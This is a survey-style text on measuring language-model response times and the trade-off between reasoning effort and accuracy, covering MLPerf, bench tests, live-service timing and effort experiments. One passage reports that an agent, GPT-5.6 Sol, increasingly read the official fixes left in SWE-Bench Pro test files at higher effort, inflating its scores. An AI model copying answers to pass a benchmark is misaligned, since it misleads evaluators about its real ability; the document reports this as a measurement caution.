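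The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a similar public benchmark, InferenceX, originally called InferenceMAX. Its latest version, announced in August in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), replays long sessions of AI agents. The vLLM project (2026), which develops the open-source engine of that name, used this version to plot tokens per dollar against the 90th-percentile speed per user, which shows buyers the trade-off between cost and speed.

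When two systems' curves cross, neither is faster throughout. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X chip beats NVIDIA's GB300 on only part of the curve. It also attributes part of the gap between old and new chips to software. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips did badly on Kimi K3 because nobody had written the tuned code that the model needs on them. Measured hardware speeds therefore depend partly on how much work engineers have put into the software for each chip.

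### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, from MLCommons, is the best-known bench test. For each test, MLCommons fixes a model, a set of questions and an accuracy target. Companies run the test on their own hardware and are scored on throughput. In the offline scenario, they can process the questions in any order with no limit on response time. In the server and interactive scenarios, requests arrive at random times, and 99% of them must stay within limits on both time to first token and time per output token.

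MLCommons set these limits for two reasoning models in version 6.0, published in April 2026:

| Test | Time to first token, p99 | Time per output token, p99 | Equivalent speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 67 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 s | 15 ms | 67 tokens/s |

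The limits allow longer waits than they appear to, because a reasoning model's first token is usually part of its reasoning. If a model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens at 80 milliseconds each, the user waits four minutes for the answer to begin, and the system still passes the server test. At the interactive limit, the wait for the same number of tokens is 45 seconds.

Limits of this kind lower throughput considerably. In version 6.0, NVIDIA's largest system, with 288 chips, produced 2.49 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario and 1.56 million in the server scenario. StorageReview confirms that both figures come from the same system. Keeping 99% of requests within the limits therefore reduced throughput by about 38%. NVIDIA also lists 250,634 tokens per second for the interactive scenario, but that result may come from a smaller system, so it isn't clear how much more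 throughput is lost there.

The accuracy target stops companies from gaining speed by using a less accurate model. For GPT-OSS 120B, a system must score at least 82.92% on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), 74.95% on GPQA Diamond and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench (programming). MLCommons measures this accuracy at high reasoning effort, but it measures speed at low effort and on a different task, summarizing medical articles, with prompts of about 5,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,250. The published speed therefore doesn't show how fast the model runs when it reaches the published accuracy, so plotting the two as one point would be misleading.

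Two further checks make cheating harder. The company must run GPQA Diamond with the system configured as it was for the speed test, to show that the fast configuration is still accurate. The average output in the speed test must also be within 10% of the reference length, since a system could otherwise finish sooner by writing less. The DeepSeek-R1 test instead uses the same questions for speed and accuracy, and it uses at least 4,388 of them, enough to estimate the 99th percentile reliably. Its interactive scenario allows speculative decoding, but only with DeepSeek's own draft component, which companies may not retrain or compress.

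MLCommons released version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference on 16 September 2026. A record 30 organizations took part, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The round added a test of a coding agent on a small local machine and a test of a complete document-search system, in which several models find passages, rank them and write an answer. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips had the best results for DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios. Less than six months after version 6.0, NVIDIA had improved its results by up to 60% through better software, so a benchmark result can go out of date even if the hardware stays the same.

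MLPerf Inference compares machines while holding the model and its accuracy constant, which is useful for buying hardware. Someone choosing between models needs to compare them on the same hardware. MLPerf results are also hard to compare with each other. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel submit results for different system sizes, models and scenarios, and each company presents the figures that suit it. Digital Matters adds that companies tune their systems for the test, so a customer who runs the same hardware with standard settings will probably see lower speeds.

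### Models on a laboratory's own machines

Bench360 is designed for the typical local setup of one machine and a few users. It records time to first token, time per output token, throughput, memory, energy, start-up time and a quality score for the task. It does this in three scenarios: one request at a time, batches, and several simulated users who send requests at random moments.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested four engines on three graphics cards, and the best engine depended on the scenario. LMDeploy responded fastest to single requests, with a time to first token of about 45 milliseconds on the A30. For batches, SGLang had the highest throughput on the two slower cards, the L4 and the A10, and vLLM had the highest on the A30. vLLM was also the most reliable with many simultaneous users. With up to 32 users, each sending 12 requests per minute, it kept the time to first token under 2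 seconds and the end-to-end time under 6 seconds. LMDeploy slows down early on a shared server, but a tester who timed only single requests would have recommended it for one.

Bench360 also shows that the memory ceiling is a poor guide to speed when requests are processed in batches. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes up 17.6 GB at 16 bits, and the 27-billion-parameter version takes up 17.4 GB at 4 bits, so the two would generate text about equally fast if only memory speed mattered. In batches, the larger model took between 12% and 163% longer per token, depending on the task. Quantization reduces the number of bytes to read but not the number of operations, and the operations matter more in a batch.

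The ceiling can also help identify misleading labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 14.5 GB model, Stuhlmann and colleagues report a time per output token of 7.2 milliseconds for batched summarization, averaged over the three cards. Reading 14.5 GB in that time would require a memory speed of about 2,000 GB per second, more than twice what the fastest card can deliver. The figure is probably the time for each pass divided by the number of requests that shared it. It is useful for comparing configurations, but no user would receive tokens that fast.

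**Long prompts on a Mac and a server.** Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, timed open-weight models on two machines at Inria, a French research institute. One was a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory, which costs about €7,000 to €8,000. The other was a server with two 40 GB NVIDIA A100 cards, and the cards alone cost €22,000 to €26,000. They sent prompts of ten lengths, from 512 to 128k tokens (k here means 1,024), and limited each response to 100 tokens. The table gives the end-to-end times for the longest prompt.

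| Model | Mac Studio | Two A100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | no complete timing | 19 s |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | about 350 s | 33 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | about 65 s | about 47 s |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 162 s | did not fit |

(The Mac's time for GLM-4.7-Flash is a calculation from the reported ratio of 10.6 between the two machines.)

At this length, the wait for the first token made up 93% to 99% of the total time. Output speed, the figure local users quote most often, would have been almost no help in estimating these waits. With a 64k prompt, the fastest models on the Mac finished in about 19 seconds.

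GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are of similar size, and both use about 3 billion parameters per token. Qwen was five times as fast as GLM on the Mac but slower on the A100 cards. The chips alone are unlikely to explain this reversal. The Mac ran llama.cpp and the A100 server ran vLLM, and one engine may handle a given model much better than the other.

Agents accumulate prompts of 128,000 tokens, though few people paste that much into a chat. In the agent sessions that MLCommons uses for MLPerf Endpoints, NVIDIA reports a median context of about 30,000 tokens at the first response and 200,000 by the three-hundredth. At each step, the server normally reuses its stored results for the earlier part of the context instead of processing it all again. Quilici and colleagues put the share of reused tokens in their dataset above 95%. The times in the table are therefore closer to the wait for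 a long new document than to the wait at a typical agent step.

### Sources of error on the bench

**Warm-up.** The first request after a model loads can be much slower than the rest. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut sent each model one short request before timing and excluded it from the results. This is right for a machine that keeps the model loaded all day, but if the machine loads the model on demand, start-up is part of the wait and can take far longer than generating the answer. In Bench360, LMDeploy took about 15 seconds to start on the A10, while TGI took more than 260 seconds on the A30.

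**Reuse of earlier prompts.** On the Mac, the time to first token rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 when the prompt went from 64k tokens to 96k. Prefill should take only 1.5 times as long if the work is proportional to length, or 2.25 times if it is proportional to the square of the length. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut built every prompt by repeating the same string, so each prompt probably began with the entire next-shorter prompt. If they ran the lengths in ascending order and the server reused its stored results from the previous prompt, it had only 16k new tokens to process for the 64k prompt and 32k for the 96k prompt. The expected factor is then between 2 and 2.9, which fits the measurements. In that case, a new document of 128k tokens would take longer than the table suggests. They do not report whether they had switched reuse off, and other causes are possible. A tester can avoid the problem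 by starting each prompt with different text.

Processors slow down when they get too hot. A laptop may answer the first few questions at full speed and later ones more slowly, and a short test will miss this. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut cite Apple's power figures for the Mac Studio, 9 watts when idle and 270 under full load, but they report no temperatures. If their longest prompts came last, heat as well as length could have added to those times. Running the prompts in random order and repeating the first one at the end would reveal the effect.

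The Mac and the server used different 4-bit-style quantization formats, GGUF and AWQ respectively. Formats differ in how many bytes they store per weight and how much work it takes to unpack the weights, and they can also change the model's answers. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut therefore describe their test as a comparison of complete configurations, not of chips. They also timed each length only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

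### Recurring faults in published timing studies

Researchers who design new serving systems make similar mistakes, and these mistakes affect which systems other people adopt. Agrawal and colleagues graded the papers behind twelve well-known systems on eight points, and none passed on all eight. They marked down Sarathi-Serve, which Agrawal and several of the co-authors had built, on two points.

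Nine of the twelve papers tested too narrow a range of requests, mostly short chats. Agrawal and colleagues examined records of real use in which the median request to a coding service had a prompt of 1,928 tokens and an output of 8. At the company behind Kimi, the median prompt was 6,345 tokens. A system tuned for one kind of work can perform half as well on another.

Eight papers reported gains at response times too slow for interactive use. LoongServe, a system for prompts of up to 500,000 tokens, took hundreds of milliseconds per input token, which over a long prompt adds up to a wait of thousands of seconds or more for the first output token.

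Nine papers relied on per-token averages that hide waiting. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two requests that each spend 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. One produces 10 tokens and the other 1,000, so their average times per token are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds, although both users wait the same 10 seconds before output begins. In one real comparison, an early version of vLLM kept 60% of requests waiting more than 25 seconds, and the chart of time per token hardly showed it. This is a good argument against Gaikwad's suggestion to divide end-to-end time by output length, at least when the undivided times are not also reported.

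Time per output token can also hide stalls partway through an answer, because a system that writes in bursts may have the same average as one that writes steadily. MLPerf's limits have this weakness because they apply to each request's average.

Seven papers left out part of the distribution of times, for example by giving only a median or a mean. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate the problem with speculative decoding on Llama 3 70B. The technique lowered the median time per output token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. The first token always took longer because the draft model had to process the prompt too. A paper could truthfully report that the technique speeds up the model or slows it down, depending on which measure it used.

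The other faults are unfair comparisons, such as tuning the new system carefully but leaving competing systems on default settings. They were less common, with two or three papers failing on each, but they can change which work gets credit for a speedup. NanoFlow's developers reported 1.91 times the throughput of earlier systems. Their own breakdown, which Agrawal and colleagues praise, showed that the new idea contributed only 16% and general engineering most of the rest.

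### From the bench to a hosted service

Timing a model on hardware the tester controls is the best way to find out why it is slow, because the tester can change the engine, the prompt length or the number of users one at a time. Someone who will run the model on the same machine with the same software needs no other timing test. The method can't be used for models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose weights are not public.

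Timing an open-weight model on a test bench shows what the hardware can do, but the model's speed on a hosted service also depends on how the provider uses that hardware. A provider that runs large batches gets more output from each card but answers each customer more slowly. Customers cannot see the batch size, so they can only time the answers.

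## Timing live services from outside

A customer who times a hosted model gets one total time that covers the network, credential and safety checks, queueing, prefill and decode. The customer also doesn't know what hardware the provider uses or how busy it is.

A tester can still estimate some parts of the response time by varying the request. Suppose the first token arrives after 0.6 seconds for a 1,000-token prompt and after 1.5 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt. The extra 9,000 tokens took 0.9 seconds, so prefill takes about 0.1 seconds per 1,000 tokens, and the remaining 0.5 seconds of each wait went to the network, the checks and the queue. This works only if the queue was equally long both times and the provider had no stored results for either prompt, so the tester has to repeat the pair of requests many times.

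### Separating the queue from the network

Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, used very short requests to look for queues in Amazon's cloud. They sent prompts of fewer than 10 tokens, so that prefill took almost no time, to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and measured the time to the first token. In August 2025 and again in January 2026, they sent 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days from each of seven Amazon regions to each of six. This produced more than 900,000 timings, or about 11,500 per experiment for each pair of regions.

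The median time to first token mostly rose with distance, but the 95th percentile did not. It was high for models hosted in London, Virginia and Oregon, even when the request came from the same region. Customers in those three places would have had the lowest 95th percentile if they had sent their requests to another continent.

In the second experiment, Martin and Dogar also timed how long it took to open a network connection. Within London, connections opened quickly and steadily but the time to first token varied a lot, so the delay arose inside the service. They think the cause was queueing, which seems likely, although a customer can't distinguish a queue from other causes, such as a few slow machines.

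The London service also had higher medians during the local daytime in both years, while Oregon had no such pattern. Demand varies with the time of day. In the AI Ping traffic that Li and colleagues studied, requests were fewest between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. But the effect on response time depends on how much spare capacity a provider has at the peak, so a tester can't measure at night and apply a standard correction for the day.

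### How Artificial Analysis times endpoints

Artificial Analysis covers more than 1,000 endpoints at more than 100 providers. Since 3 November 2026 its method has worked as follows:

1. Every six hours, a program in Google's us-central1 region, in Iowa, sends requests to each endpoint. (For models that their makers are retiring, the interval is 18 hours.)
2. The requests include prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and agent tasks that take several turns and use tools. All endpoints get the same work in a given run, and the work changes from run to run.
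3. The program sends several requests at once, to imitate normal use.
4. For each type of work, the company takes the median of the run's requests. An agent session counts as one sample.
5. It averages these medians over the past five days, which normally means 20 runs.
6. It averages the types of work, with equal weight, to get the headline figure for the endpoint.

Varying the prompts matters because speculative decoding runs faster when the small draft model predicts the text accurately, and its accuracy depends on the kind of text. A tester who always asked for the same kind of answer could overstate or understate an endpoint's speed on other kinds.

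The published method omits how many requests the program sends at once, so readers can't place the results on a curve of throughput against speed per user. Artificial Analysis also averages only the workloads it could measure, weighting them equally. For an endpoint that can't accept 100,000-token prompts, the average therefore excludes the prompts with the longest prefill, which can make the endpoint look faster than one that handles them.

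A response time given for a model rather than a specific endpoint usually comes from the developer's own API, and an open-weight model may be much faster on another host.

Testing from a single region favours providers with servers nearby, as the company acknowledges. How much this matters depends on the measure. An extra 0.2 seconds of network delay would double a time to first token of 0.2 seconds, but would make no practical difference to someone who waits 20 seconds for a reasoning model's answer.

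A request that fails because of a server error, a rate limit or a timeout counts as an output speed of zero. Using the median for each run limits the effect of these failures. If three requests in ten fail and the other seven run at about 100 tokens per second, the median is still about 100. If six in ten fail, the median for that run is zero, but one such run among 20 lowers the five-day average by only 5%.

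Buyers therefore need the separate error rate, which Artificial Analysis has published since the revision. It includes rate limits, timeouts and requests still running at the deadline, but not the tester's own mistakes or answers that a safety filter blocked. The rates vary a lot between providers. On 24 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers of this open-weight OpenAI model. Four had an error rate of 0.0%, while CoreWeave's was 11.9% and DeepInfra's was 31.6%.

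### What the revision did to "output speed"

The November revision included the wait for the first token in output speed, but it also changed several other things that affect the figure.

| | Before 3 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Time counted | First token to last | Whole request |
| Headline work | 10,000-token prompts | Average of all types of work |
| Period | Median of the past 72 hours | Average of run medians over five days |
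| Load | Single and parallel prompts, reported separately | The same sustained load for all work |
| Token count | One OpenAI tokenizer for every model | The provider's own count |
| Time to first answer token | Estimated | Timed on each request |

A reader can adjust a published output speed to include the wait for the first token. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed output speeds from 33 tokens per second for CoreWeave, the slowest provider, to 1,851 for Cerebras, the fastest. Cerebras sent its first token after 0.49 seconds and finished after 1.84 seconds. At 1,851 tokens per second, it would produce about 2,500 tokens in the 1.35 seconds between. Dividing that by the full 1.84 seconds gives about 1,360 tokens per second, roughly a quarter less than the published speed.

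The same calculation for CoreWeave lowers its speed only from 33 to 32, because its first token took just 1.46 of the 77 seconds. The new definition therefore reduces the fastest services' figures most, and the gap between these two providers shrinks from a factor of 56 to 42.

In November the gap was much smaller still. Artificial Analysis now ranks providers by minutes per task, which it calculates by dividing a task's output tokens by the new output speed. Cerebras took 0.9 minutes and CoreWeave 11.0, a factor of about 12. DeepInfra, which had been somewhat faster than CoreWeave in August at 45 tokens per second, took 86 minutes in November, nearly eight times as long as CoreWeave. Its failed requests may explain part of this. The providers may also have changed their services between August and November, and the published figures are not enough to separate the effect of any such changes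 from that of the new method. A chart combining the August and November figures would therefore show large changes in speed that may not have happened.

The new token count complicates comparisons between models because their tokenizers divide text differently. If two models each write the same 750 words in ten seconds, but one tokenizer divides them into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their output speeds are 100 and 120 tokens per second, although a reader receives the text equally fast. Gaikwad therefore recommends counting with a single reference tokenizer. But when a provider hides the reasoning, a tester has no text to count and must use the provider's own figure. This problem with tokenizers doesn't arise when comparing the same model at several providers.

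The revision more clearly improved the measurement of time to first answer token. Artificial Analysis used to estimate this time from the model's average number of reasoning tokens and, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, assumed 2,000 where it had no average. The August figures for gpt-oss-120b imply 2,000 reasoning tokens at every provider. If one provider's settings had made the model reason for twice as long, the old estimate would not have shown it.

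### Stopping providers from favouring the test

A provider that recognized a tester's requests could make its service look faster than it is, for example by running those requests in smaller batches. In tests by Stuhlmann and colleagues, a request in a batch of 16 ran more than two and a half times as fast as one in a batch of 128.

Artificial Analysis's terms forbid providers to identify its traffic by account, key, address or pattern, to send it to reserved hardware, to run it in smaller batches, or to answer it with a different model or level of quantization. Providers may use features that any customer can get on the same terms, such as caching or a published faster tier.

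To check, the company sends identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts that look like any developer's. If the results differ materially, it investigates and may then publish the independent results, remove the provider from its rankings or say publicly what happened. This should catch a provider that favours a known account, but not one that recognizes the style of the test prompts, because the independent accounts send the same prompts. Gaikwad suggests varying the work and comparing the results with samples of real traffic.

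Some ways to speed up a service affect every customer alike, so they don't break rules about test traffic, but they can make the answers worse. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 endpoints were significantly less accurate than a copy of the model that the company ran itself.

### Variation from hour to hour

In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked at how much a service's response time varies when the request stays the same. They called eight models from five providers once an hour for five days in July 2025, from a machine in Wisconsin. Every request asked for a detailed story on the same subject, with a limit of 512 output tokens.

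The end-to-end time for Llama 3.1 405B, hosted by Together AI, ranged from 6.50 to 449.89 seconds. The longest wait was 69 times the shortest, and neither the question nor the length of the answer can explain the difference. Bian and colleagues suggest it was caused by queues for scarce chips or disturbances in the provider's cloud.

But this range depends on only two of about 120 calls, so a single stuck request can produce it. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, uses all the calls. It was 3.7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 135% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models are old, but these figures show that a hosted service can be steady, and that one provider's customers may need a much larger safety margin than another's.

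A few extreme calls can distort this measure as well. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 135% from Wisconsin, 106% from Utah and 43% from South Carolina. Fewer of the requests from South Carolina probably happened to get stuck, since the network route is unlikely to make that much difference.

On 24 July, Together AI served Llama 3.1 405B faster than Llama 3.1 70B, although the 405B model has almost six times as many parameters and would be far slower on the same hardware under the same load. Timings from that day alone would accurately describe what Together AI's customers experienced, but would mislead anyone planning to run the models locally about which is faster.

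Customers can pay to reduce response times and some of their variation. Over three days in September 2025, Bian and colleagues compared OpenAI's default service with its more expensive priority tier. GPT-4o's mean end-to-end time was 9.39 seconds on the default service and 5.08 seconds on the priority tier, and the coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 16%. If the answers ran to the full 512 tokens, priority customers received about 101 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token, compared with about 55 on the default service. Together AI's dedicated hardware also gave steadier times than its shared service, but it is billed by the minute, which makes it expensive for customers who send few requests.

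In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). When a provider sells the same model at several speeds, anyone who publishes a response time has to name the tier. A fair comparison of two models should also consider price, because a tester could otherwise make either one look faster by paying more for it.

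### Slow responses and agents

Li and colleagues timed customers' own requests instead of sending test requests. The sample can be very large, and providers cannot favour test traffic because there is none. However, customers choose where to send their work, so a provider that attracts long prompts may look slow for that reason alone.

The researchers measured the share of responses slower than a fixed threshold. Some providers stayed below 0.3% while handling more than a million calls, and others came close to 5% with fewer calls. But the researchers have not published the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether "slow" means ten seconds or two minutes. The paper declares a conflict of interest because several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping.

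Even low rates of slow responses add up within a short agent task. If slow responses occur independently, an agent making 20 calls in a row has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one response slower than the 99th percentile. The chance of at least one slow response in 20 calls is about 6% at a provider where 0.3% of responses are slow, and 64% at one where 5% are.

One slow response can account for most of the time a task takes. Twenty calls at 6.5 seconds each, the shortest time in the hourly test of Llama 3.1 405B, take 130 seconds. If one of them takes 450 seconds instead, the task takes 573.5 seconds, and a faster model would make little difference.

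Slow responses probably cluster in time, because a busy hour affects everyone using the service. Suppose that 1% of responses are slow overall, but that they all fall within 5% of the hours, when one response in five is slow. An agent that makes 20 calls per task has a 99% chance of getting at least one slow response if it starts in a bad hour, and will get none if it starts at any other time. About 5% of tasks are then affected, instead of the 18% expected if slow responses were independent, but most affected tasks get several. The average is 0.2 slow responses per task in both cases. A user who can wait an hour and try again should prefer clustered slow responses, while a company that must serve its customers in the busy hour would rather have them spread out.

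Averages of medians, such as the ones Artificial Analysis publishes for single requests, don't show how slow the slowest responses are, so a buyer who plans to run agents also needs to see the high percentiles.

### Mistakes in designing a probe

A small number of requests gives an unreliable picture of the slowest responses. With 120 requests, a tester has a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of seeing no response slower than the 99th percentile. Another tester might see three and conclude that the service is unreliable. Martin and Dogar timed far more requests, about 11,500 for each pair of regions, but they sent them in 288 rounds of 40. Requests in the same round probably met the same queue, so these timings contain less information than 11,500 spread evenly over the three days.

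Stored results from earlier prompts can distort timings of live services, as they do in bench tests. To reduce this effect, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left at least two hours between repeats of a question in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. When timing agents, a tester should allow stored results to be reused, because real users benefit from the reuse too.

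**Timeouts and retries.** If a tester discards requests that take longer than 60 seconds, the slowest responses are missing from the results and the service looks faster than it is. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 900 seconds and 15 retries, and they timed each request from the first attempt to the final response, which is how long a user would wait if their software retried automatically. With this method, a recorded time of two minutes may be one slow answer or a quick answer after several errors, so the tester should also report the number of retries.

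Their study compared the official API for GPT-4o with ten gateways, companies that resell access to other firms' models. It reports that the slowest gateway took between 5.99 and 273.38 seconds on mathematics questions, compared with 2.67 to 121.84 on the official API. For each gateway and type of question, the shortest and longest times are almost exactly the same multiple of the official API's, 2.24 in this case. Independent measurements would rarely match so closely, so the figures are probably not raw timings, and they are weak evidence of how gateways differ.

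Li and colleagues found providers that return an error message, or nothing, with the status code that normally means success. A program that checks only the status code will record these failures as very fast answers. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer finishes quickly. The tester has to check the content of each response before counting its time.

Many simple test programs are closed-loop, meaning they send a request and wait for the answer before sending the next one. An open-loop program sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Gaikwad requires open-loop testing for measuring how a system behaves as load rises, because a closed-loop program slows down along with the service and so never pushes it beyond its capacity.

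The effect also appears in small tests. Suppose a service normally answers in one second but stalls for the first minute of a ten-minute test, then answers all the waiting requests at once.

| | Sends a request every second | Waits for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 600 | 540 |
| Requests delayed by the stall | 60 | 1 |
| Mean response time | 4.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 99th percentile | 55 s | 1 s |

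The closed-loop program spent one minute of the ten-minute test waiting, but recorded the stall as one slow request out of 540, too small a share to affect the 99th percentile. If sixty customers had arrived during that minute, all of them would have had to wait.

An agent, however, waits for each reply before it makes its next call, so closed-loop testing is the right way to measure how long one agent's task will take, as long as the tester reports the time for the whole task. A company whose customers arrive independently of one another should instead send test requests on a schedule, without waiting for earlier replies.

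## Experiments that change speed and watch accuracy

To measure how much accuracy is lost when a model answers faster, researchers change one thing, such as how long the model reasons or how many bits store each of its weights, and give every version the same questions. Timings of live services show which model answers sooner, but they can't show this loss because two services usually differ in model, hardware and settings at once.

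### Reasoning effort

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested chatbots on eye charts, asking which way each symbol faced. Extended reasoning raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 seconds to 85. It also slowed GPT, from 70 seconds to 104, but GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. The times are rough because the testers used a stopwatch and included their own handling of the chat.

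Other studies have tested more than two settings. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at four levels of reasoning effort on the same multiple-choice questions. They counted tokens rather than measuring time, so the times below assume 100 output tokens per second and exclude the wait for the first token. MedXpertQA is a set of hard medical questions.

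| Effort | GPQA Diamond | Tokens | Time | MedXpertQA | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 123 | 1.2 s | 42.4% | 69 | 0.7 s |
| Low | 85.1% | 559 | 5.6 s | 53.4% | 331 | 3.3 s |
| Medium | 88.1% | 1,207 | 12.1 s | 53.2% | 593 | 5.9 s |
| High | 88.1% | 2,006 | 20.1 s | 53.0% | 924 | 9.2 s |

On GPQA Diamond, going from no reasoning to low effort adds 4.6 points of accuracy per second of waiting. Going from low to medium adds less than half a point per second, and medium to high adds nothing. Medium effort got only six more of the 194 questions right than low effort, a difference that could be chance.

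Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found a similar plateau with Claude Haiku 5.5. The model had to accept a simulated laboratory sample, reject it or keep working on it, and the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. They measured regret, the average value lost by not making the best choice, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 and accepting a bad one loses 1. Low effort cut regret from 0.268 to 0.057. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable improvement, although high effort raised the 99th percentile of response time from 8.6 seconds to 14.2.

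How long accuracy keeps improving with more reasoning depends on how hard the questions are for the model. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy hardly changed beyond 256 reasoning tokens on two sets of routine mathematics problems, but that on AIME, a much harder competition, it never settled. In *BeyondBench* (2025), higher effort raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy on easy tasks from 52% to 96%, while the larger GPT-5 stayed at about 97% at every setting. Gains can continue for longer on demanding work. According to DeepSeek's figures, quoted in *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. *PetriBench* (2026) also found that more effort consistently helped, with diminishing returns.

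A flat curve can also mean that the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was the same at every requested length, but the actual lengths differed by less than a factor of two. Testers therefore need to report the tokens used as well as the setting.

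### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

*CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. On its 200 questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the accuracy of one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The study suggests that extra reasoning can lead a model to use more image details that it has misread.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models recognize questions that have no determinate answer. They did so 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% when instructed to reason at the greatest length. On control questions with answers, reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points.

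Some apparent declines at higher effort are probably noise. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to debug neural networks. On nine problems, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at xhigh, and there is no obvious reason for medium to be the worst. Gemini 4 Neon's decline is better supported, with scores of 37% at medium and 28% at xhigh across all 42 problems, though it fully solved slightly more of them at xhigh.

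In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared which tasks models solved at each effort setting. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, the higher setting. At xhigh it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a smaller check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results are better evidence that extra effort often fails to help than that it does harm.

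The researchers also found that effort changes what an agent does. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the original test files let agents look up the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the fixes and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A plot of the original scores against effort would therefore overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because part of the gain came from copying.

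Turning reasoning off doesn't always save time either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call may be quicker without reasoning, but the agent made about four times as many.

### Stopping a model before it finishes

Cutting off a model's reasoning to meet a deadline can make it less accurate than if it had not reasoned. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), Skywork-R1V3 scored 68.9% on MMMU, a test with images, when it answered directly, but 61.6% when its reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens. It needed about 4,000 tokens to do clearly better than answering directly, scoring 72.3%, and it reached 76.0% with 16,000.

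Wang and colleagues stopped seven reasoning models partway and made them answer immediately. Runs that finished within the limit kept their normal answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 65.5% after 500 tokens, 71.7% after 1,500 and 75.0% after 4,000, compared with 76.9% for complete runs. Part of the loss came from how the models turned unfinished reasoning into an answer. When the researchers gave the last 1,000 or so tokens to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text, accuracy at 1,500 tokens rose to 75.8%.

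They estimate from token counts that this combination would take 16.5 seconds per question, compared with 72.6 for complete reasoning, but they never ran it live. Running a model at low effort may be a simpler way to get the same benefit. GPT-6 Luna at low effort cost less than the combination in all 28 comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18 of them.

Prompting can make a model easier to interrupt. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a message saying that time was up when a model was 25 tokens short of a fixed limit. On school mathematics with a limit of 150 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B got 56.3% right when told to work step by step and 88.8% when told to give a quick answer first and then check it. The second prompt makes the model behave more like Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithm, because the model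 has an answer ready early.

### Late answers can be the valuable ones

Suppose a model answers 45% of requests before the deadline, and its answers are worth 0.16 on average. Multiplying the two gives a delivered value of 0.07 per request, but this is correct only if late answers are worth the same as prompt ones. The earlier example of model Q relies on the same assumption.

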